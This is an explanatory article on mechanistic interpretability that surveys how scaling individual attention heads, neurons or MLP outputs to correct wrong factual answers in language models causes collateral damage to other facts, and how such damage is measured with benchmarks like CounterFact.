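# Collateral damage from component-level fixes to factual recall in language models

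## What is a component-level fix, and what counts as collateral damage?

Language models learn many facts from their training text, but they get some wrong. A model might complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Kraków". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs, sometimes trace an error like this to a few parts of the model. They then test the diagnosis by making those parts stronger or weaker. If the model then answers "Warsaw", that supports the diagnosis.

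A component-level fix ("fix" for short) changes the strength of chosen components in a language model to correct its factual answers. A component is one attention head, one MLP neuron, or the whole MLP output of one layer. The target facts are the questions whose answers the fix is meant to correct. Collateral damage is any unwanted change that the fix causes outside the target facts.

### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

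Almost every large language model today is a transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model's layers update one after another. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer never overwrites it, only adds to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the layer's attention part adds, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what its MLP adds.

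Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and $a$ is the sum of their outputs. At each position, a head assigns attention weights to that position and all earlier ones. The weights are never negative and sum to one. The head's output is $h_i = \sum_{c} A_{ic} v_c$, where $A_{ic}$ is the weight on position $c$ and $v_c$ is the vector the head derives from that position.

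The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network) processes each position separately. Its hidden units are called neurons. Neuron $k$ computes one number $n_k$, its activation, and adds $n_k$ times a fixed output vector $w_k$ to the stream, so the MLP's output is $m = \sum_k n_k w_k$ up to a constant.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, so the token with the highest logit is the most probable next token. Because the residual stream is a sum and the step to the logits is close to linear, a researcher can estimate how much each head or neuron adds directly to the logit of "Warsaw". This estimate, called direct logit attribution, is a common way to pick a component to change.

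*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the most common account of what happens in between. Applied to the Polish example, the account is that MLPs in the lower layers enrich the vector at the token "Poland" with many things associated with the country, including its capital. Information about the relation, "the capital of", moves to the last position, "is". Heads in the upper layers then attend from "is" to "Poland" and carry over the one attribute that fits the relation.

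Geva and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 questions for each that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2, they set the early MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero, ten layers at a time. This cut the share of subject-related words among the subject vector's top 50 tokens by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer dropped by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 questions, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the last position whose top token was the final answer, and at least one MLP layer did so in 31.3%.

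All of those were questions the models got right. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) sorted wrong answers by the stage that had failed. If the true answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer's MLP output at the subject, they counted the error as a failure of extraction by the later heads, and otherwise as a failure of enrichment. Extraction failures accounted for 77.9% of errors in Llama-2 and 69.8% in Pythia, but only 32.7% in GPT-J. The 1% cutoff is a convention, but sorting errors this way gives a researcher a reason to suspect late heads in one case and early MLPs in another.

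### Where the account is in dispute

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) give a rival account of how models recall capitals. For "The capital of France is", they found two heads in GPT-2 small that carry "France" itself to the last position, where a late MLP then pushes the residual stream towards "Paris". Geva and colleagues mostly assign that last step to heads, so someone trying to fix a wrong capital would find a different component under each account. The accounts overlap, though, because one of the two heads could already map some countries to their capitals without help from a later MLP.

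Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argue that no single component recalls a fact on its own. In Pythia-2.8b they found "subject heads" that write attributes of the subject, "relation heads" that write many possible answers to the relation (such as many capitals, regardless of the country), heads that do both, and MLPs that also raise the scores of the whole class of possible answers. Most of these components would fail alone, but the right answer scores highest because their contributions add up on it.

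The pathway also varies by architecture. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models and found that early MLPs matter most in GPT models and most LLaMA models, while early attention layers contribute heavily in Qwen-based ones. The Qwen finding depends partly on the method. Blocking early attention outputs harmed recall substantially, but when they kept the subject's restored vector and corrupted only the most influential attention layer, the measured effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B shrank by just 8.25%, against 83.55% for the corresponding MLP layer. They attribute the gap to information travelling by other routes, and leave the cause of the architectural difference open.

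The newest challenge to the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers is *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026). For 2,000 facts in each of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for a set of layers that was enough to process the subject but would not be if any layer were removed. The sets averaged about six layers in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and many had gaps. About four in five facts also had a longer, deeper set that worked. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading", though they acknowledge that it is unknown whether models use these alternative sets without intervention.

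A newcomer is still likely to meet that view. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) both locate factual recall mainly in the MLPs. The second paper adds that its one-neuron-per-feature picture is a simplification, since real models spread features over many neurons. It seems reasonable to treat the enrichment-then-extraction account as a decent first approximation for GPT-like models and to expect exceptions in any particular model.

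### The operations

Fixes and the diagnostic tests behind them use a small set of operations. Each one replaces a term in the sums above.

| Operation | Original term | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling a head | $h$ | $\alpha h$ |
| Scaling one attention weight | $A_{ic} v_c$ | $\alpha A_{ic} v_c$, other positions unchanged |
| Zero ablation | any component's output | 0 |
| Mean ablation | any component's output | its average over a set of other prompts |
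| Doubling a neuron | $n_k w_k$ | $2 n_k w_k$ |
| Scaling an MLP output | $m$ | $\alpha m$ |

A scaling factor α of 1 leaves a component unchanged, 0 removes it, and a value above 1 amplifies it. A negative α makes the component suppress the tokens it normally promotes. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, set α to −0.7 for a single head in Pythia-1.4b, the seventh head of layer 15 in their numbering. They multiplied the head's value vectors, which correspond to $v_c$ above, by α. The head's output is a weighted sum of these vectors, so it scales by the same factor. The researcher also has to choose whether to apply the change at every token or only at one, such as the last.

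Scaling one attention weight is more selective. It strengthens what the head takes from "Poland" without changing what it takes from "capital". The weights then no longer sum to one, unless the researcher rescales them. To block a position entirely, Geva and colleagues instead set its raw attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, so that position got no weight and the remaining positions divided its share. This is close to multiplying the weight by zero, but it also slightly strengthens what the head takes from the other positions.

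Zero and mean ablation can give different results for the same component. For example, a relation head might raise the logits of many capitals for any country. Zero ablation removes that increase. Lv and colleagues instead used mean ablation, replacing a component's activation with its average over prompts that use the same template but name other countries. This would barely affect the relation head, because its output on "Poland" is already similar to its output on "France" or "Peru". Mean ablation over such prompts removes what is specific to Poland and keeps what all the prompts have in common. A report that "ablating head X had no effect" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation was used and, for mean ablation, which prompts were averaged.

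Scaling a whole MLP output is the least selective of these operations, since it amounts to scaling every neuron in the layer at once, typically thousands of them. After any of these operations, later layers compute from an altered residual stream, so the effect can go beyond the component's direct contribution to the logits.

### How this differs from knowledge editing

Knowledge editing means permanently changing a model's weights to replace one named fact. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, is the standard example. The editor states the subject, the relation and the new answer. ROME takes the pattern of neuron activations that the subject produces in one MLP layer, the key $k_*$, and finds an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the layer's output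 matrix $W$ just enough to map the one to the other:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \hat{W} k_* = v_*$$

$C$ records which activation patterns are common in ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is a vector proportional to the gap between the old output and the desired one. For any other input with activations $k$, the edit adds $\Lambda$ multiplied by $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$ to the output. This number measures how much $k$ overlaps with the subject's key $k_*$, so the output changes little when the overlap is small.

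A fix that scales a head by α adds $(\alpha - 1)h$, where $h$ is the head's output, on every input where the head is active, whether the question concerns Poland, Portugal or a football club. It can only strengthen or weaken what the head already writes, so it can't specify an answer. An edit differs from scaling because it encodes one particular fact, not because it is permanent. Scaling can be permanent too, since multiplying the head's output weights by α once gives the same model as multiplying its output by α on every run.

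### Kinds of collateral damage

Other facts about the target subject are at risk first. Chughtai and colleagues found subject heads that respond to the subject regardless of the question. On a prompt asking which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still adds noticeably to the logit of "basketball". Amplifying that head to fix a question about Jordan's sport would also push the model toward answering "basketball" when asked about his nationality. They measured the head at its normal strength, so this harm is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

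A fix can also damage recall of the same relation for a neighbouring subject, meaning a similar subject for which the true answer is usually the same. Meng and colleagues used several editing methods to insert the false statement that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine into GPT-2 XL, then asked the model about another physicist, Robert Millikan. Before the edits, the model had called Millikan an astronomer, which is not quite right. After edits with KE and MEND, two rivals to the ROME method, it put him in medicine. ROME did not change the field the model gave him. These are edits rather than scalings, but a fix can cause the same kind of damage.

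Facts with no evident link to the target may also change. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick chose their head and their α on questions about world capitals, then applied both without changes to CounterFact, a collection of facts from many domains, such as which company created a computer chip. The model gave fewer answers from memory, fewer from the prompt, and more that matched neither. The setting that had worked for capitals did not carry over, although each prompt contained a false statement, so the test did not measure plain recall of unrelated facts.

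The same experiment had a large effect on how the model used information in its prompt. The researchers told Pythia-1.4b, for instance, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital. Across 62,992 such prompts, the model originally gave the in-context answer (the one stated in the prompt) 26% of the time and the memorised one 43% of the time. With the single head at α = −0.7, it gave them 86.2% and 4% of the time. The researchers wanted this change, but it would be serious collateral damage for someone who turned the head down because it kept supplying a wrong capital, since the model would now usually repeat whatever capital a user mentioned.

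Fluency is the quality of the generated text, regardless of whether it is true. After KE edited a fact about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL produced a sentence that ended by repeating the word "medicine". By contrast, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick saw no substantial change in text quality when they scaled their chosen attention heads, though they describe their setting as limited.

Finally, a fix can damage general abilities such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and following a pattern set by examples. Lv and colleagues found two heads that carry country names. One of them, head 0 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small, is active across a variety of tasks, including some that depend only on examples in the prompt. Silencing it to change an answer about capitals could therefore harm performance on those tasks too, though only testing them would show how much.

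### Damage and plain failure

A fix that fails on its target has not necessarily caused collateral damage. When Yu, Merullo and Pavlick turned their memory head up instead of down, hoping for more correct capitals, the share of memorised answers rose only from 43% to 50%. That is a weak result on the target, and it doesn't measure harm elsewhere. A fix that changes one wrong answer, "Kraków", to another, "Gdańsk", has also failed without, so far as anyone knows, damaging anything. Failures on rewordings of the target question count as failures on the target too. One of the fine-tuning methods that Meng and colleagues tried left the model describing Curie as a medical man under one wording and as the discoverer of radium under another. They class this as a failure to generalise, distinct from the spill-over onto Millikan.

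Two methods can correct about the same share of errors but do very different amounts of collateral damage, which is why the hallucination study by Yu and colleagues scored them on separate sets: paraphrases of questions the model had got wrong, and questions it had got right. The study's own remedy was fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by further training, and it compared this with other methods. On a set of real search-engine questions, showing Pythia five worked examples corrected 22.6% of the paraphrased errors, and DoLa, a method that contrasts the predictions of later and earlier layers, corrected 23.8%. Both did about equally poorly on the errors, but the model kept 98.5% of the answers it had previously got right with the five examples and 66.5% with DoLa.

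## Why does changing one component disturb other facts?

Scaling a component changes its output on every prompt where it is active, including prompts about facts the model already recalled correctly. Part of the effect on those facts can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but the rest depends on how later layers respond, which is harder to predict.

### The arithmetic for a head

Scaling a head by α adds $(\alpha-1)h(x)$ to the residual stream, where $h(x)$ is the head's output on prompt $x$. Each token $t$ has a fixed vector $u_t$ in the unembedding matrix, the last matrix in the model, and its logit is roughly the dot product of $u_t$ with the final stream. So before the final layer normalisation, which rescales the whole stream, the logit of $t$ moves by

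$$\Delta \ell_t(x) \approx (\alpha-1)\, u_t \cdot h(x)$$

The dot product is the head's projection on the token. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) derive the same linear relation for whole layers, provided the normalisation scale stays fixed. The formula covers only the head's direct effect on the logits.

An answer is right when its logit beats every rival's. Let $m(x)$ be the right answer's lead over its strongest rival, which is negative when the model is wrong, and let $d(x)$ be the part of that lead that the head contributes directly. After scaling, the lead is

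$$m'(x) = m(x) + (\alpha-1)\,d(x)$$

The table applies this to three prompts. The numbers are invented, and each city name counts as one token.

| Prompt | Right answer and rival | Lead at α = 1 | Head's part of the lead | Lead at α = 3 | Lead at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Poland is | Warsaw, Kraków | −2.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 | −3.5 |
| The capital of Brazil is | Brasília, Rio de Janeiro | +1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 | +2.0 |
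| The capital of Egypt is | Cairo, Alexandria | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.3 | −0.2 |

The fix targets the Poland prompt, where the head raises Warsaw's score relative to Kraków's by 1.5. Tripling the head adds another 3.0, which corrects the error. On the Brazil prompt, the model originally favoured Brasília over Rio by 1.2, even though this head favoured Rio by 0.8. Tripling the head adds another 1.6 in Rio's favour, so the answer changes to Rio. Silencing the head would instead break the Egypt answer, which depended on it.

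The useful range of α can be very narrow. The Poland answer becomes right once α passes 1 + 2.0/1.5, or about 2.33, and the Brazil answer becomes wrong once α passes 1 + 1.2/0.8, or 2.5. Every other fact has its own threshold, which depends on the size of its lead relative to the head's effect on that lead. Facts that the model gets right by a small margin are the most at risk.

This much is close to a mathematical fact about transformers. Whether real heads behave as in the Brazil row is an empirical question, but there is reason to think some do. The relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found raise the logits of many capitals regardless of the country, and the correct capital may not always gain the most.

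The final normalisation doesn't correct the Brazil answer, because it divides the whole stream by one number, which scales every lead equally and can't reverse any of them. If the extra output made that number 10% larger, Rio's lead of 0.4 would become about 0.36. This is exact for RMSNorm, the variant in Llama models. GPT-2's LayerNorm also adds a learned constant, which could reverse a very small lead.

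### One neuron, or a whole MLP output

A neuron differs from a head in that it always writes in the same direction, $w_k$. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, write the logit change for any such fixed direction as the activation times the direction's projection on the token. Scaling the neuron therefore gives

$$\Delta \ell_t(x) \approx (\alpha-1)\, n_k(x)\, u_t \cdot w_k$$

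The neuron promotes the same tokens in the same proportions on every prompt, and only its activation $n_k(x)$ varies. Suppose that each unit of activation raises Warsaw's score relative to Kraków's by 0.5 and Rio's relative to Brasília's by 0.4, and that the activation is 5 on the Poland prompt and 2 on the Brazil prompt. Doubling the neuron's output raises Warsaw by another 2.5 relative to Kraków, which corrects the error. It also reduces Brasília's lead over Rio by 0.8, from 1.2 to 0.4, so that answer stays correct. Tripling the output reduces the original lead by 1.6, which flips the answer to Rio, as tripling the head did.

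A neuron that is silent on a prompt can't disturb that prompt, which is a reason to expect narrower damage from neurons than from heads. But in the newer Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a linear term, so it can be negative. When it is, the same neuron pushes the opposite way, towards Kraków, and amplifying it makes that push stronger.

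For a whole MLP output, the changes from all the layer's neurons add up:

$$\Delta \ell_t(x) \approx (\alpha-1) \sum_k n_k(x)\, u_t \cdot w_k$$

Suppose that on the Poland prompt, one useful neuron favours Warsaw over Kraków by 2.5 and the rest of the layer favours Kraków by 1.0. The layer's net contribution is 1.5 towards Warsaw, so tripling its output adds 3.0, as would scaling the useful neuron alone by 2.2. Suppose also that on "The capital of Australia is", the useful neuron is inactive, the model as a whole favours Canberra over Sydney by 1.2, and the layer's other neurons favour Sydney by 0.7. Tripling the layer's output shifts the balance 1.4 towards Sydney, so the model answers Sydney. Scaling only the useful neuron would not have affected this prompt.

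These sums only work for components that write at the last position, because only those have a direct route to the next token's logits. The early MLPs that, according to Geva and colleagues, enrich the vector at "Poland" affect those logits only through later heads. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers changed the final logits a great deal, although those layers had almost no direct effect. The projection formula may therefore predict almost no change from a fix to an early MLP when the real change is large.

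### Why a rank-one edit spills differently

ROME's rank-one edit reaches another subject only as far as that subject's key overlaps with the target's. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, wrote this spill as a formula. If $k_e$ is the edited subject's key and $k_j$ the key of some other subject, one edit changes the layer's output for the other subject by

$$p(k_e,k_j)\,(v_e - Wk_e), \qquad p(k_e,k_j) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_e)^{\top}k_j}{(C^{-1}k_e)^{\top}k_e}$$

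The bracket is the change the edit makes to its own subject's output, from $Wk_e$ to $v_e$. The coefficient $p$ measures how much the two keys overlap after $C^{-1}$ discounts activation patterns that are common everywhere. It is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a subject whose key is perpendicular to the edited one after this discounting. If the full edit were worth a 3.0 shift toward the new answer, and all of it reached the logits unaltered, a subject whose right answer led the new one by 1.2 would keep its right answer at any overlap below 0.4, because 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.2.

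Scaling a neuron is also a rank-one update. Multiplying neuron $k$'s output weights by α adds $(\alpha-1)w_k e_k^{\top}$ to $W$, where $e_k$ is a vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The overlap between two prompts is then just the ratio of their activations on that neuron, which was 2/5, or 0.4, in the example above. Two subjects can differ on thousands of other neurons and still receive the same change, whereas ROME's overlap depends on the whole activation pattern. This is the main reason to expect a fix to be less specific than an edit, but the argument comes from the formulas and doesn't show how the two compare in practice.

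Even for edits, the overlaps are rarely zero. Hu and colleagues computed $p$ for every pair among 128 subjects, in each layer of 11 models from GPT-2 small to Llama-2 13B, and found noisy non-zero overlaps in every layer. Most were close to zero, but a few were large. Hu and colleagues attribute the overlaps to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

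Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, the overlaps between keys were generally more concentrated around zero in larger models. The trend doesn't hold across families, since the Llama-2 models showed more overlap than the much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia ones. Some pairs also kept a high overlap at every size. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, medium and large and of GPT-J, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95. Hu and colleagues conclude that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer would change Bukovsky's too.

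Hu and colleagues explain such pairs by the subjects being closely related, but in both of their examples the two subjects also end in the same characters. The other example, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J. If the keys come from the subject's last token, as in ROME, the first layer's keys contain little information about the earlier words, so shared spelling could explain the overlap as well as shared meaning can. This effect should be weaker in the middle layers, where editors usually work, though Hu and colleagues report that overlap generally increases with depth.

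The overlap formula also leaves out how later layers respond to an edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero, and tested whether it could undo edits to facts it had not been trained on. In GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the layer's weights made the original answer more probable than the new one again for 82% of unseen ROME edits. They conclude that ROME writes an unusually strong signal that later layers attend to too much, which hides the old fact without erasing it. The mask result supports the claim that the old fact survives. It also suggests that edits, like fixes, get some of their effect from how later layers respond to a strong signal.

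### Components with several jobs

Changing a head can damage other facts even if the head only recalls capitals, as the Brazil example shows. If the head also has unrelated functions, the damage can extend beyond factual recall. Researchers call components with unrelated functions polysemantic.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimated how many attention heads in GPT-2 small do more than one task. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, which people can often interpret. The researchers trained one on each attention layer and scored how much each head contributed to each feature. For each of the model's 144 heads, they judged by hand whether the ten highest-scoring features belonged together, and found that they did for only 14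 heads. They infer that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

The 90% figure is rough. It comes from human judgement of ten features per head in one small model. Kissane and colleagues say they may have missed heads whose features share a more abstract pattern, which would make 90% too high. It could also be too low, because the 14 heads are only candidates, and a head whose top ten features match could still do something else through its lower-ranked features.

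They checked one head without using the autoencoder. Head 2 of layer 10 seemed both to copy digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and to predict the random-looking characters at the end of web links. On synthetic data for each task, ablating this head changed the model's loss more than ablating any other head in the layer. This is experimental evidence that the head contributes to two unrelated tasks. It is an inference that amplifying the head to correct one task would disturb the other, but this seems hard to avoid because the factor α scales whatever the head writes, for either task.

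### Activations outside their usual range

A head at three times its normal strength writes vectors that the rest of the network may never have received in training. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) warn that ablation can put a model into internal states that no input could produce, and that it may then behave erratically. They advise against zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, likewise describe mean ablation as less risky. These warnings are about removing components, but it seems reasonable to extend them to amplification, perhaps with more force, because the size of an ablation is limited by what the component normally writes, while the scaling factor α has no upper limit.

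Amplifying a component's output can weaken information unrelated to the fix, because later layers normalise the stream before they read it. If the extra output makes the stream vector longer, normalisation shrinks everything else in it. The effect should be small for one head at a modest α and larger for a whole MLP output.

The same α can also be a mild change on one prompt and an extreme one on another. Ahmad and colleagues measure an intervention on a neuron against the gap between its activations on a true statement and on a matching false one, and call the result a dose. Values between the two activations count as the natural range. They apply the idea to ablation, but it works for amplification too. If a neuron's activation is 2.5 on the true statement and 1.5 on the false one, the natural range extends 0.5 either side of a midpoint of 2.0. Tripling the activation on the true statement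 sets it to 7.5, which is 5.5 from the midpoint, or 11 times as far as the edge of the natural range. If the two activations had been 2.5 and −2.5, the tripled value would have been only three times as far from the midpoint as the edge of the range.

Later components respond predictably only within limits. In the four models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the response was nearly linear within the natural range and flattened out beyond a full reversal of the signal. A response measured at α = 1.2 may therefore not predict the response at α = 5.

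### Self-repair

When a researcher ablates a component, later layers often make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's original top answer. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to that answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An earlier hypothesis was that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

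Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair when removing single heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

Self-repair can hide the effect of a fix. In the table above, silencing the head lowered Cairo's score by 0.5 and made the Egypt answer wrong. If later layers restored 70% of that loss, Cairo would lose only 0.15 and still lead by 0.15. A researcher would see no damage on that prompt and might conclude that the head had no part in the answer. But self-repair is too unreliable to count on as protection. Rushing and Nanda found that, for the same head, it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was close to zero, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss,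 so that ablating the head raised the right token's logit.

Some of what they measured as self-repair would not protect an answer at all. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every logit grows. With scale factors $S$ before ablation and $S'$ after, they derive

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE}$$

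where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution. If the right token's logit is 15, $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the head's contribution falls by 0.5, the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, and call the figure directional. But the same factor multiplies the rival's logit, so the lead barely benefits. Studies that report a single logit will therefore tend to show more repair than studies that report a lead. This may be part of why Ahmad and colleagues, who measured the gap between "true" and "false" tokens, could attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to normalisation. They also swapped activations instead of ablating heads, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

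Other repair comes from particular components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) revisits a case in GPT-2 small where the model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three heads do much of the name copying. Ablating all three changed Mary's lead over John, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each group separately. This is a copying task, not factual recall, but if recall works the same way, two fixes that each look harmless could do harm together. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in any test that changes one component at a time.

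Researchers disagree about whether backups are dormant. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many later components already oppose the upstream signal in the intact model, and that ablation removes this opposition rather than switching the components on. They tested this on a task where models judge statements true or false. Of the 81 downstream directions that the main neurons could reach, 68 responded in proportion to the size of the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. In the GPT-2 small circuit that Gong and colleagues studied, seven of the ten heads that could be tested also responded in proportion to the signal, and all seven opposed it. The evidence for the proportional response is good within the signal's natural range, but it comes mainly from one task, and the three remaining heads could be true backups.

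The dispute matters for amplification. If a later neuron cancels 70% of what a head writes, an example from Rushing and Nanda, then tripling the head also triples the cancellation. The fix on Poland would add 0.9 instead of 3.0, and the model would still answer Kraków. To get Warsaw, the researcher would have to raise α to about 5.5. On the Brazil prompt, where there might be no cancellation, that α would take 3.6 from Brasília instead of 1.6. Uneven compensation can therefore make a weak fix damaging, because the researcher chooses α to fix the target prompt, and the same α has its full effect on prompts without cancellation.

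Extending this to amplification is an extrapolation, because Ahmad and colleagues weakened and reversed the signal but never strengthened it. The nearest direct evidence is a small experiment by Rushing and Nanda on one head in GPT-2 medium. They tripled the head's output and added it to the stream that the same head reads. The head then contributed less to the right token, and the drop grew with the multiplier. Other heads did the opposite and contributed more. Compensation for amplification is therefore possible, but the direction of the response seems to depend on the head. Compensation could explain the weak result that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick got when they turned their memory head up, although their experiment can't distinguish it from the simpler possibility that the head mattered little to those answers.

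## How is damage to other facts measured?

Calculating a head's direct effect gives only a first estimate of how a fix will affect recall of other facts, so researchers have to test that recall. Most of the tests come from knowledge editing, where the main difficulties have been deciding which other facts to check and what counts as a change.

### Neighbouring subjects

Along with ROME, Meng and colleagues released COUNTERFACT, a set of 21,919 records. Each record contains a false statement for an editing method to insert, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". Darrieux was a French actress, so a model that outputs "English" after the edit almost certainly does so because of the edit. Each record also has ten neighbourhood prompts about similar subjects for which the original answer is true. One of those for Darrieux is "The native language of Montesquieu is", which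 the model should still complete with "French" after the edit.

Let $o^c$ be the correct answer, $o^*$ the inserted one, and $P^*_n$ the edited model's probabilities on neighbourhood prompt $n$ of $N$. The two standard scores are

$$\text{NS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbf{1}\!\left[P^*_n(o^c) > P^*_n(o^*)\right], \qquad \text{NM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(P^*_n(o^c) - P^*_n(o^*)\right)$$

The Neighborhood Score (NS) is the share of prompts on which the correct answer is still more probable than the inserted one. The Neighborhood Magnitude (NM) is the average gap between the two probabilities. The table below shows the Montesquieu prompt under two imaginary edits, with invented probabilities. No token outside the first three rows has a probability above 0.04. The last three rows use measures explained later in this section.

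| | Before | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| English | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Latin | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| All other tokens, unchanged | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Passes the Neighborhood Score test | yes | no | yes |
| Neighborhood Magnitude | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Top-1 overlap with the original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
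| Top-2 overlap with the original | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Edit A makes the model give the new answer, English, for Montesquieu as well, which is the damage the Neighborhood Score was designed to catch. Edit B makes the model wrongly answer Latin, but the prompt still passes because the score compares the correct answer, French, only with English.

Even an unedited model doesn't get a Neighborhood Score of 100%. GPT-2 XL scored 78.1% before editing and 75.4% after ROME, while unconstrained fine-tuning of one layer brought it down to 40.4%. On GPT-J, fine-tuning lowered the score from 83.0% to 10.3%. These scores need to be compared with the unedited model's and read alongside a measure of whether the edit worked, because an editor that does nothing leaves neighbouring facts intact. Meng and colleagues therefore take the harmonic mean of the Neighborhood Score and two success rates, one on the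 edited statement and one on paraphrases of it. On this combined score, unedited GPT-2 XL gets 30.5 and ROME gets 89.2.

An older test uses zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), a question-answering dataset. Each record pairs an edit with one unrelated fact, and the locality score is the share of unrelated facts that the edited model answers correctly. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with each of seven methods. All seven look harmless on this test, including MEND, which had cut the Neighborhood Score from 78.1% to 37.9%. Meng and colleagues conclude that zsRE's score is "not a sensitive measure of model damage", because its unrelated facts are drawn from a huge range of possible facts, while damage is most likely close to the edited subject.

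### Putting the edited fact in the prompt

The Neighborhood Score can miss damage that appears only when something in the prompt triggers it. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in GPT-2 medium. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call this problem "loud facts".

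The COUNTERFACT+ benchmark places the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For example, a prompt about Montesquieu becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". Tests on the benchmark covered ROME, constrained fine-tuning of one layer, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several MLP layers, with one edit made at a time.

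| Model | Editor | NS on COUNTERFACT | NS on COUNTERFACT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | none | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J | constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-2 XL | none | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL | constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76% | 14% |

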